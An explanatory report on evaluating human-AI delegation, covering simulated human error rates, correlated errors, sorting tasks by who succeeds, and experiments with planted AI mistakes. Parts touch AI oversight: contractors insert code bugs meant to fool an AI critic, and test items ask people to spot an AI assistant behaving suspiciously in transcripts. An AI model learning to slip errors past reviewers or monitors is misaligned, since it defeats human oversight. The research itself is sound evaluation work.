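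The tester runs the AI first, then gives the simulated person two success rates, one for items the AI gets right and one for items it gets wrong. In the refund example from the first section, the AI is right on 80 of 100 requests. If the clerk is right on 75% of those 80 and 50% of the other 20, the table has the same values as in that section. The right-hand column shows the results if the tester keeps the same totals but assumes that the errors are independent.

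| | Two success rates (75% and 50%) | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both-succeed | 60 | 56 |
| Human-only | 10 | 14 |
| AI-only | 20 | 24 |
| Both-fail | 10 | 6 |
| Best possible score | 90 | 94 |

The clerk is right on 70 requests in both columns. But with independent errors, perfect delegation appears to add 14 successes to the AI's 80, when it really adds 10. Assuming independent errors overstates the gain whenever people and the AI tend to find the same items hard.

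Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the human's accuracy on items the AI gets right, and *b* the human's accuracy on items it gets wrong. The human's overall accuracy is *A* × *a* + (1 − *A*) × *b*, and the most that delegation can add to the AI's score is (1 − *A*) × *b*. If a tester can measure only one thing about real people before simulating them, *b* is a good choice, because *a* can then be calculated from *A*, *b* and the overall accuracy.

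These are averages, so with only 20 AI failures and *b* = 0.5, random draws will often give eight or twelve human-only cases instead of ten. The tester can fix the counts or use more items. Either way, every delegator should be tested on the same set of drawn outcomes.

Another problem is that the clerk's failures, chosen at random within each group, follow no pattern beyond their link with the AI's failures, so a delegator has nothing else to learn about the clerk. A delegator that could predict every AI failure would send those 20 requests to the clerk and score 90, the maximum, without knowing anything about the clerk's strengths.

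The tester can fix this by combining the two success rates with a formula like FiFAR's. The clerk's chance of error still depends on features of the request, such as its length. The tester searches for one β that gives the clerk an average error rate of 25% on requests the AI gets right, and another that gives an average of 50% on the rest. This produces the chosen table and gives the clerk weaknesses that a delegator can discover.

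### Groups of experts and changing skill

A delegator may have to work with people it has never met. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) studies this situation with ten simulated experts and a delegator that sees a few of each expert's past decisions. On tasks with ten classes, each expert is always right on eight and always wrong on the other two. On a traffic-sign task with 43 classes, each expert knows 34. Ramgolam and colleagues chose these numbers because a system rarely passes work to weak experts, while nearly perfect experts make the AI unnecessary.

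The experts are less varied than they may seem. Any two sets of eight classes out of ten share at least six, so a delegator that treated all the experts alike would still be right about most classes. The experts are also perfectly consistent, so a delegator could learn everything about one of them from a single past decision in each class. It would need many more examples to learn about a real person.

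*HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) describes a synthetic data set covering health care, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. Its simulated users vary in expertise on a continuous scale. They accept or override an AI's recommendation, so the data describe advice-taking. To turn the data into paired test cases, a tester would also need to know what each user would have done without the recommendation.

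Skill can also change during the work. In FiFAR, analysts can be absent and can handle only a limited number of applications, but their abilities stay the same. A tester could add tiredness by raising β₀ with each application an analyst handles. Raising β₀ from −2 to −1.5 over a shift would increase the chance of wrongly rejecting an application with *s* = 0 from 12% to 18%. The chance of an error would then depend on how many applications the delegator had already sent to that analyst, so the tester would have to calculate it for each possible workload instead of using a fixed label of "human succeeds".

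### Borrowing errors from real people

Another option is to draw the simulated expert's answers from answers that people gave. Mozannar and Sontag did this with 10,000 photographs, each labeled by 50 online workers. For each photograph, their expert gives one of the 50 labels at random. It is right 95.22% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Its mistakes fall on photographs that people find confusing, which no formula for generating errors can guarantee. But because each answer may come from a different worker, the expert has no personal habits for a delegator to learn.

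Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on half of these photographs to predict when the expert will be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the missing human results for 50,000 other photographs. A delegator trained with the filled-in results reached a team accuracy of 96.29% on the remaining half of the original photographs, compared with 95.09% for a method based on confidence scores. The test used answers drawn from real workers. If it had used filled-in results too, the delegator could have scored well by copying the first model's mistakes about people.

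### A check with real participants

All of these simulations assume that a person's chance of success on an item stays the same however the item reaches them. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested AI delegation on 196 real participants. They performed better and were more satisfied with the task when the AI delegated items to them, whether or not they knew it was delegating. The study attributed the improvement to higher self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task well.

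This supports the simulations' main prediction, that delegation can help, but casts some doubt on their fixed success rates. Part of any improvement should come from people receiving items that suit them, and a simulation would predict that part. If confidence also matters, a person may do better on the same item when it comes with others they can handle than when they do the whole set alone. A tester can check this by giving one group the whole set and another only a delegated selection, then comparing their accuracy on the items both groups did.

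### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can answer a question as if it were a clerk or a nurse, without anyone writing a formula for its errors. The evidence from 2025 is mixed on whether it makes the mistakes a real clerk or nurse would make.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than existing cognitive models, and it also worked on some modified tasks. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, got much worse results from language models playing a simple money game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 units and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less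 than the other player. Nearly all the approaches they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices, and the failures varied unpredictably with factors such as the language of the instructions.

Centaur's training suggests that a large record of human choices helps, but a tester who had such a record for the task at hand would have less need of a stand-in. Neither study measured whether the model fails on the same items as people do, which matters most for a delegation test. When the AI being tested is also a language model, the stand-in may share its weaknesses, as the second model did in Madras and colleagues' approach.

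A stand-in can match the real refund clerk's overall accuracy but make errors on different requests. Suppose both are right on 70% of all requests, but on those the AI gets wrong, the real clerk is right 50% of the time and the stand-in only 20%. If the AI gets 20 of every 100 requests wrong, the test set would have 4 cases that only the human gets right instead of 10, and delegation would seem to offer little benefit. To catch the error, the tester can ask real clerks to answer a few hundred requests, including many that the AI gets wrong, and compare their success rate on those with the stand-in's.

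## Sorting real tasks by who gets them right

A tester with access to real people and a working AI system can give both the same tasks and see who succeeds, instead of inventing errors for them. In the refund shop, the tester takes a few hundred old emails for which a senior manager has settled the right decision. Several clerks and the AI system then decide each email without seeing anyone else's answer. The AI decides each email several times, since its answers can vary between runs. The tester then compares the answers with the manager's decisions to sort the emails into the four kinds of case.

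The sorting is only as accurate as the manager's decisions. If the AI was right about an email and both the clerks and the manager were wrong, the email will enter the test set as a human-only case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an audit of the answer key for a set of rough numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors. Human-only cases can be nearly that rare, so the tester should recheck the answer to each one.

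### One hundred photographs

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, used this procedure in 2018 with 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Online participants chose among ten labels for each photograph. An image-recognition model got 77% right, and 149 people working alone averaged 71.7%. If each photograph went to a party that would get it right, whenever there was one, the average person and the AI would reach 89.9%.

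Those three figures fill in the table. On average, 12.9% of the photographs were human-only cases (89.9 − 77.0), 18.2% were AI-only, 58.8% were both-succeed and 10.1% were both-fail. People were right on about 76% of the photographs that the AI got right and 56% of those it got wrong, so some photographs were hard for both.

Another 154 participants could either label each photograph or pass it to the AI, whose overall accuracy they knew. They reached 74.0% accuracy, less than if they had passed every photograph to the AI. When the AI delegated instead, it kept a photograph if its confidence score was at least 0.717 and otherwise passed it to a person. This arrangement reached 87.0% accuracy.

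Fügener and colleagues simulated the AI's delegation. A further 146 people labeled all 100 photographs, and the researchers then calculated what each person would have scored with the AI delegating. Because they had both parties' answers to every photograph, they could also try other cutoffs, and the result stayed above 84% for any cutoff from 0.65 to 0.81. A tester with a complete set of solo runs can likewise try a new delegation rule without recruiting more people.

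Nobody knows how the people who delegated would have labeled the photographs they passed on, so the researchers had to judge their choices to delegate by how well the solo group had done on each photograph. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of the solo group got right, participants were no more likely to pass on the harder ones. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people misjudge their own abilities. In a second experiment, explaining a good delegation rule to participants raised their accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could have been chance.

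### From photographs to nine kinds of question

Xu and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. For each question, they collected three to five human answers from a pool of 420 online participants and 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They set aside one source of factual questions because the AI was right on 98.3% of them, which left little for a person to add. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to tune the delegation rules and the other 952 to test them.

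Judged by the most common human answer and the most common AI answer, the 952 test questions include 390 both-succeed cases, 266 AI-only cases, 85 human-only cases and 211 both-fail cases. The study's headline figure of 8.9% human-only cases is a share of these test questions, not of all 1,886. Restoring the source that was too easy for the AI would lower that share to at most 7.8%.

The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a perfect delegator would have reached 77.8%. The best rules that Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3%, a gain of four questions. One of these rules sent people only nine of the 85 questions that only people got right. Since the net gain was four, it must also have sent them about five questions that only the AI got right. Xu and colleagues put their chance of detecting so small a gain at 5.4%, so the result doesn't establish that the rules beat the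 AI alone.

The rules that reached 69.3% also have a practical problem, because they compare the AI's confidence with the person's or require the person's to be high, and nobody knows how confident a person is in an answer until they have done the task. A rule that used only the AI's confidence scored 69.2%.

The table below breaks down the 85 human-only cases by source. The last column shows the number expected if human and AI errors were independent within each source.

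| Source | Test questions | Human majority right | AI right | Human-only cases | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a web search | 180 | 69% | 87% | 11 | 17 |
| Reading comprehension, long texts | 180 | 61% | 81% | 16 | 21 |
| Reasoning puzzles and similar tasks | 232 | 30% | 62% | 16 | 26 |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44% | 68% | 9 | 12 |
| Very hard exam questions | 88 | 13% | 19% | 5 | 9 |
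| Deception detection (three sources) | 184 | 66% | 73% | 28 | 29 |

If human and AI errors were independent, the two overall accuracies would imply 148 human-only cases. Calculating this separately for each source lowers the estimate to 114, because some sources are hard for both people and the AI. The actual count is 29 lower still, because people and the AI also find the same questions hard within a source.

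Deception detection is the exception, with almost exactly as many human-only cases as independent errors would produce. In these questions, a participant reads a transcript and says whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. They make up 19% of the test questions but a third of the human-only cases, and Xu and colleagues consider them a particularly promising area for combining human and AI judgment.

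Half of those 28 cases come from a single source with 64 test questions, and chance could explain them. The human majority there was right only 42% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is worse than tossing a coin. The AI got 27 of the questions wrong, and coin tosses would have turned 13 or 14 of those into human-only cases, about the same as the 14 observed. When Xu and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that people noticed familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI noticed small departures from instructions in routine work. If this pattern is real, a new group of participants should do much better than chance on the same 14 questions.

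### Looking for human-only cases where the AI is unsure

Xu and colleagues also examined 122 test questions on which the AI had reported low confidence. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and the human majority on 35.2%, while a perfect delegator would have reached 53.3%. These percentages correspond to 46, 43 and 65 questions, so only the human majority was right on 19 questions, only the AI on 22, both on 24 and neither on 57.

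Choosing questions this way raised the share of human-only cases from 8.9% to 15.6%, but it also raised the share of both-fail cases from 22% to 47%. The AI tended to be unsure about questions that people couldn't answer either. Individual participants were right 43.5% of the time when the AI was right and 19.3% when it was wrong. If one participant's answer is used instead of the majority's, the perfect delegator's score drops to 49.7% and the human-only share drops to 12%.

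Participants working "unassisted" could search the web and use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. Some of their answers may therefore repeat an AI's mistakes, which would make human-only cases look rarer. This is acceptable if people doing the real job use the same tools, but a tester who wants to know what a clerk can do alone has to take the tools away.

On the graduate-level science questions, the first option was always correct. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time on these questions, compared with 20.9% on the other multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues consider the effect on their overall results small. But 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy on these questions, and there is no way to tell from it how much of their success came from knowledge and how much from a habit of picking the first option. Shuffling the options for each participant would have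 prevented the problem.

### Writing questions to divide people and AI

If existing tasks contain too few human-only cases, the tester can commission new ones. For the quiz tournaments, Gor and colleagues had trivia experts write questions that neither side could easily answer alone, but on which each side's strengths were meant to make up for the other's weaknesses. People have trouble recalling precise facts and linking distant subjects, while AI systems have trouble with indirect references and reasoning that depends on cultural knowledge. Each game had a theme that targeted a known human or AI weakness.

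They then measured the result on the 420 questions that teams answered before seeing any AI advice. A question counted as harder for one side if that side's average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the other's, and as hard for both if each side scored below 40%. Of these questions, 45% were harder for people, 11% were harder for AI, 18% were hard for both and 26% were balanced. Even experts trying to exploit AI weaknesses wrote about four times as many questions that favored the AI as favored people, so a tester can't label a case by its writer's intent.

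These categories are also looser than the four kinds of case. If people get a question right half the time and AI systems a quarter of the time, the question is harder for AI, but a person given it will fail half the time. The teams gave 1,440 answers to the 420 questions, or about 3.4 per question. With so few answers, one team's mistake can change the human average on a question by 30 points and move the question into another category.

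On the questions open to delegation, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. Together, the teams gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting could have added. They muted more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AI systems did worse, but 73% of their muting decisions came too late.

Those estimates have a gap, which Gor and colleagues acknowledge. When an AI teammate answered first and was wrong, the whole team was shut out of the question, so nobody found out whether a human player would have got it right. Researchers could estimate this by asking other players of similar skill the same questions with no AI present.

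### How luck gets into the labels

Suppose each clerk has a 60% chance of deciding a particular email correctly. If the tester asks three clerks and takes the majority decision, that decision will be right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). In the other 35.2% of cases, the tester records that the human fails. Asking five clerks raises the majority's accuracy to only 68.3%.

The damage is greatest when the tester uses these labels to pick cases where the two sides differ. Imagine 1,000 emails that each need a yes-or-no decision. Every clerk and every run of the AI has a 60% chance of being right on each email. No email suits one side better than the other, so delegation can't help. The tester collects three answers per email from each side and takes each side's majority answer, with the following results on average.

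| | AI majority right | AI majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human majority right** | 420 | 228 |
| **Human majority wrong** | 228 | 124 |

The tester now has 228 emails that only the human got right and 228 that only the AI got right, all by luck. A perfect delegator would get 876 of the 1,000 emails right on the recorded answers, but no delegator could expect to get more than 600 right with new answers from one clerk or one run of the AI.

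Picking only the most clear-cut cases doesn't solve this. On about 14 of the 1,000 emails, all three clerks would be right and all three AI answers would be wrong. On a new attempt at these emails, the clerks and the AI would again each be right 60% of the time, even though the emails look like the best human-only cases in the set.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so selection usually exaggerates a true difference instead of creating one. Suppose clerks have a 90% chance of getting each email right in one half of the set and a 60% chance in the other half, and the tester keeps only the emails that three out of three clerks got right. The recorded success rate is 100%, but new clerks would get about 83% of the selected emails right. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean, and it affects any set of cases chosen for extreme results.

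More answers per item make the label more stable, and extra answers are easy to get from an AI. If each of 20 runs has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. But the label then describes the majority vote, and if the shop's AI will read each email only once, its chance of success is still 60%.

### Scoring with answers that played no part in the sorting

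The simplest remedy is to use some answers to sort the items and others to score the delegator. With five human answers per email, the tester could sort on three and score on the other two. In the 1,000-email example, the held-out answers would be right 60% of the time in every group, and the apparent benefit of delegation would disappear.

All of a participant's answers should go into the same half. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study answered about 18 questions each, so one careless or very able person could affect many labels. If that person's answers were split between the halves, their carelessness or ability could influence both the sorting and the scoring.

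For a test set that others will reuse, recruiting new participants is better. After choosing the final cases, the tester gives them, with the same instructions, to people who took no part in the sorting, and runs the AI on them again. Publishing the success rates from both rounds shows how much of the original contrast was luck. If people were right on 100% of the human-only cases in the first round and 70% in the second, 70% is the figure to use.

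The tester can also replace each label with an estimated probability, since three correct answers out of three don't guarantee that the next person will succeed. One standard correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, which turns three out of three into 4/5, or 80%, and none out of three into 1/5, or 20%. This pulls estimates toward 50%, which suits tasks on which nothing is known beforehand. Individuals got Xu and colleagues' hardest exam questions right only 9.5% of the time, so for those questions the tester should pull the estimate toward 9.5% instead.

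Luck still inflates a perfect delegator's score when it is calculated from these estimates, because the delegator picks the party with the higher estimate, and the higher estimate is more often too high. The tester can reduce this inflation by using one set of answers to choose the better party and a separate set to calculate the score.

The tester also can't tell from a probability who will succeed. If 60% of clerks are right about an email, every clerk may have a 60% chance of being right, or six in ten may know the relevant rule while the others always get it wrong. The difference doesn't matter if emails go to whichever clerk is free. If they always go to the same clerk, the tester needs that clerk's answers to many similar emails, because asking about the same email twice mostly tests the clerk's memory.

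### When the people or the AI change

These labels describe particular people and a particular AI system. Xu and colleagues tested members of the public and one model, GPT-5-mini, and they warn that experts could produce very different results, especially on the science questions. They also note that the model may have been trained on some of the publicly available questions, in which case its success on them would overstate how well it does on new ones. Gor and colleagues' 16 AI systems ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy on the same quiz questions, so a question that was hard for the average system may have been easy for the system on a given team.

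Different AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

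Both figures cover only questions that more than one model had missed, so they don't show that when one model misses a question, the next will too. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. So for about 83% of the questions the best model missed, at least one other model was right. If the shop replaced its AI, many of the old human-only cases could become both-succeed cases.

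Different models' errors are more strongly correlated when the answer is a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 models on rough estimates and reports correlations of about 0.65 between two models' average errors on each item, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting 568 events. It cites 2014 research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

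People and models overlap less reliably in which questions are hard for them. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which language models took human exams. The overlap was partial and varied widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models made the questions look easier than they were for students.

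Testers still have to measure which questions people fail, rather than rely on a model to predict them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the difficulty students experienced, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' experience. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty on a large reading and writing test. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily predict human failures better.

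Updating the AI labels is cheap because the tester can run each new version on every item. Updating the human labels costs more. At £15 an hour and about 53 minutes per person, Xu and colleagues' main round of human answers cost roughly £5,700 in pay. To save money, the tester can keep every individual answer, with a record of who gave it, when, and with what tools, and occasionally give a random sample of the old items to new participants. If the new success rates match the old ones, the existing human answers are still usable. If clerks have since had new training or better software, the rates will probably differ, and the tester will need to measure the whole set again.

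## Controlling when the AI is wrong in experiments with people

Solo runs show which tasks each party gets right, but not how people behave when they work with an AI system that sometimes fails. To study this, testers need the AI to fail while people are using it. If the refund shop's AI is right on 80% of emails and a manager handles ten in a test session, there is an 11% chance that the AI gets all ten right. Testers therefore decide beforehand which cases the AI will get wrong.

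Most experiments of this kind test advice. The design also works for delegation, although planted errors then cause different problems.

### Three ways to place the errors

The tester can run a real AI system on old cases, save its output and choose a set that contains enough mistakes. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 advice trial in which 22 physicians read 16 descriptions of patients. An AI system had listed ten possible diagnoses for each patient, and eight of the lists left out the correct one through the system's own mistakes. Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment similarly used an image-recognition model's real answers to test delegation.

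A tester can also script the output instead of using a working AI. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of AI advice in augmented reality, a simulated AI suggested the best target in five of eight trials, a poorer one in two and the worst in one. The study counts this as 75% accuracy because it gives half credit for each of the two poorer targets, but the AI suggested the best target in only 62.5% of trials.

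A tester who scripts the AI's answers can show one participant a right answer and another a wrong answer to the same case, so the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference between the participants. The tester can't do this with recorded errors, and the cases the AI got wrong may also be harder for people. But scripted errors may fall on tasks that no real AI would fail.

Scripts can also leave out some kinds of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a US Military Academy sample with the general public, covers only cases where people follow wrong advice. It leaves out cases where people miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it, as when the shop's AI overlooks a forged receipt and the clerk then misses it too.

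For long pieces of work, such as code or reports, the tester can take good output and insert a fault. This leaves most of the work realistic, and the tester knows exactly where the fault is.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave scripted advice to 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

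Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study has no unaided ratings. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone.

### Where the human half of the pair comes from

The saved or scripted output gives the AI's result on each case. To get the human's result, the tester needs people to do the same cases without the AI. In the 2021 trial, 11 of the 22 physicians worked without the AI's lists, so each patient had 11 unaided diagnoses. That is few enough for luck to affect whether a case is labeled a human success or failure.

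People remember cases, so having each person do every case twice, once alone and once with AI, makes the AI's effect harder to isolate, even if it seems more efficient. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then diagnosed the same 40 with a language model's help later that day. Any improvement combines the model's help with the benefit of a second look. A group that did the cases twice without AI would show how much the second look contributes. Reversing the order would be worse, because a physician who has seen the AI's answer can't then diagnose the case independently.

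The usual solution is to give each person different cases with and without the AI, and to vary which cases those are from person to person. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians each assessed nine patients from a set of 45, the first three alone and the next six with AI. No clinician saw the same patient twice, but each patient received an average of about 17 unaided assessments (259 × 3 / 45).

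At the end of a delegation test, the tester can also ask participants to do a random sample of the tasks they delegated to the AI. This would show directly whether they were right to delegate them. The request should come as a surprise, because participants who know they will have to do the work anyway have less reason to delegate it.

People who have just used an AI may also work differently without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effects of getting the AI for the first time, getting used to it and losing it. Suppose clerks in the refund shop reach their twentieth email with these success rates:

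| First 19 emails | Twentieth email | Success rate on the twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 70% |
| Without AI | With AI | 78% |
| With AI | With AI | 74% |
| With AI | Without AI | 66% |

Clerks do eight points better when they first get the AI, but habit then reduces that gain to four. Clerks who lose the AI do four points worse than those who never had it. If the tester keeps switching the same clerks between aided and unaided emails, their unaided rate will probably be between 66% and 70%, and the human half of the pair will look too weak.

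Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such changes over time. They recommend that some participants always have the AI and some never do, while others start or stop using it at different times. The right human success rate for a delegation test depends on the workplace. If the AI has handled most of the shop's emails for a year, the clerks may be more like participants who lost the AI than those who never had it.

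### Joint Activity Testing with nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods at Ohio State University tested people with AI predictions that ranged from very good to very misleading. They used Joint Activity Testing, which measures people and technology together as the work gets harder. The university's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the resulting graphs, which plot performance against difficulty to show where performance collapses.

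In their 2025 study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. They always had the patient's vital signs and lab results. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), which the researchers wrote, lists four conditions:

- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
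- AI notes highlighting relevant parts of the patient's data
- both the prediction and the notes

Good performance meant more concern for patients heading toward an emergency and less for the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) puts the gains slightly lower, at 50% to 60%, and the largest loss at over 100%.

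A loss of more than 100% is possible because the study measures how well participants told the two groups apart. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergencies at 7 and patients who are not in danger at 3, a difference of 4 points. A 60% gain widens the difference to 6.4, and a 100% loss reduces it to zero. With a 120% loss, the nurses rate the patients who are not in danger 0.8 points higher than the emergencies.

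Averaging would hide this reversal, because a 60% gain on nine cases and a 110% loss on the tenth still average to a 43% gain. The researchers therefore want testers to report results separately for good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Testing 462 people makes the results for these ten cases more reliable, but only a few of the ten can have the most misleading predictions, and we can be less sure how well the results apply to other patients.

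The notes had little effect when participants also saw a prediction. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The study tests advice, but its no-AI condition is also useful for testing delegation. The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy. Some of these may be human-only cases, but a nurse given misleading advice may get them wrong too. A tester who took the human result from the aided condition would then wrongly record them as both-fail cases.

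### When the AI hands the decision back

Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing delegation. Their clinicians decided whether patients with severe breathing problems had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and chose the treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, and a real AI model had made a separate prediction for each. For the last six patients, one group of clinicians saw all the predictions. Where a prediction was wrong, the other group instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. The researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect filter.

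The results below cover only the predictions that the filter picked out for withholding.

| | Clinician alone | AI prediction shown | AI defers to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The middle column shows the effect of bad advice. The right-hand column matters for delegation because most simulations of it, including Fügener and colleagues', assume that people do equally well on a case regardless of how they receive it. Here the clinicians missed significantly more needed treatments when the AI deferred to them, perhaps because some took the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Their accuracy also fell by seven points, but this drop was not statistically significant.

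The clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for the other conditions, so this was a mixture of delegation and advice. The patients they assessed without AI help also always came first, which kept the AI from influencing the baseline, but tiredness could have contributed to the later mistakes. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, people did better on work that an AI delegated to them, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task. A tester can measure the effect by giving two groups the same cases and telling only one group that the AI passed them on.

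### Inserted bugs and natural ones

A common objection to planted errors is that they don't look like real ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study at OpenAI, compared planted bugs with natural ones. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to check that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT code that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem.

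The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, partly because of how the two sets of bugs were selected. The contractors were trying to fool a reviewer, while the comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already caught. Natural bugs that nobody noticed may be just as hard to find as the inserted ones.

Another result from McAleese and colleagues suggests that people do miss many natural errors. They ran an AI reviewer on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. Where the reviewer reported a problem, people who read its report agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without such reports, second raters gave a much lower rating to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the AI had reported a problem.

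The inserted bugs also differed in kind. An AI reviewer trained mainly on them learned not to report many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs. Human participants who practice on planted errors might develop the same habit. However, raters agreed more often about whether a review had found a specific known bug than about the review's overall quality, so inserted bugs make reviews easier to score.

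When a computer can check the answers, the tester can find natural errors without waiting for a person to notice them. McAleese and colleagues asked a model for many solutions to hard programming problems and used automatic tests to find which passed and which failed. They asked contractors to pick the passing solution from a pair. With enough attempts by the model, they found pairs in which people struggled to tell which solution passed. A tester could add errors found this way to an experiment with planted errors and see whether participants respond to both kinds the same way.

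All of this concerns people who read the AI's work. A delegator chooses before the work exists, so the look of a planted bug can't affect that choice. Which tasks contain the errors matters more. If the shop's AI really fails on emails with several complaints, but the script spreads its failures at random, a manager who has learned to spot those emails gains nothing from that knowledge. Recorded errors avoid this problem because they stay with the tasks on which the AI actually failed.

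### Participants with little at stake

Participants' motives can make a planted-error study unrealistic even when the errors are natural. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked for evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Nine of the studies it collected found evidence and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three used experts on tasks that matched their real work and found much weaker evidence.

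The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were also experts on a familiar task, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by 12 points. But they were filling in an online survey and might have checked more carefully with a patient in front of them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when corrections took extra work. If a test lets people overrule the AI with one click but the real software requires a written reason, the test will probably make them look more careful than they are at work.

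### How many errors, and when the first one comes

Testers like to plant many errors because each one gives them something to measure. Jabbour and colleagues drew half of the AI-assisted patients from those with at least one prediction selected for withholding, to get enough data on wrong predictions.

A high error rate can teach participants to distrust the AI. Suppose the tester draws emails from a large set in which the shop's AI is wrong half the time, although its real error rate is 20%. After ten emails with feedback, a manager has an 83% chance of having seen at least four AI errors, compared with 12% at the real rate. If she then sends more emails to the clerk, who is right 70% of the time, her choice is sensible in the experiment but would be a mistake in the shop, where the AI is right 80% of the time.

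The simplest remedy is to use the AI's real error rate and recruit more people. If each manager handles ten emails and the AI gets two of them wrong, the tester needs 200 managers to observe 400 choices on emails that the AI gets wrong. If the AI got five wrong, 80 managers would be enough. Using the real rate costs two and a half times as much, but the AI in the experiment then errs as often as the real one.

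If that is too expensive, the tester can keep participants from learning the error rate. The augmented-reality study gave them no feedback after each trial and no accuracy figure. Participants in an advice test may still notice obvious mistakes, but a delegator who sees neither the AI's output nor the results can learn almost nothing about how often it is wrong. Real managers get complaints from customers, so a test without feedback shows how they choose at first but not after a month.

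Wang and Baiocchi cite earlier research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people skeptical and led them to later rely on it too little. A higher error rate makes the first mistake come earlier, on average. If *k* of *n* cases are errors and their order is random, the average position of the first error is (*n* + 1) / (*k* + 1). In ten cases, this is about 3.7 with two errors and 1.8 with five.

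The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong one could appear. If the 12 wrong suggestions had been placed randomly among all 50, the first ten would all have been correct only about 5% of the time. The results therefore describe people who had good reason to trust the system. Radiologists who saw an early mistake might have followed fewer of the later wrong suggestions.

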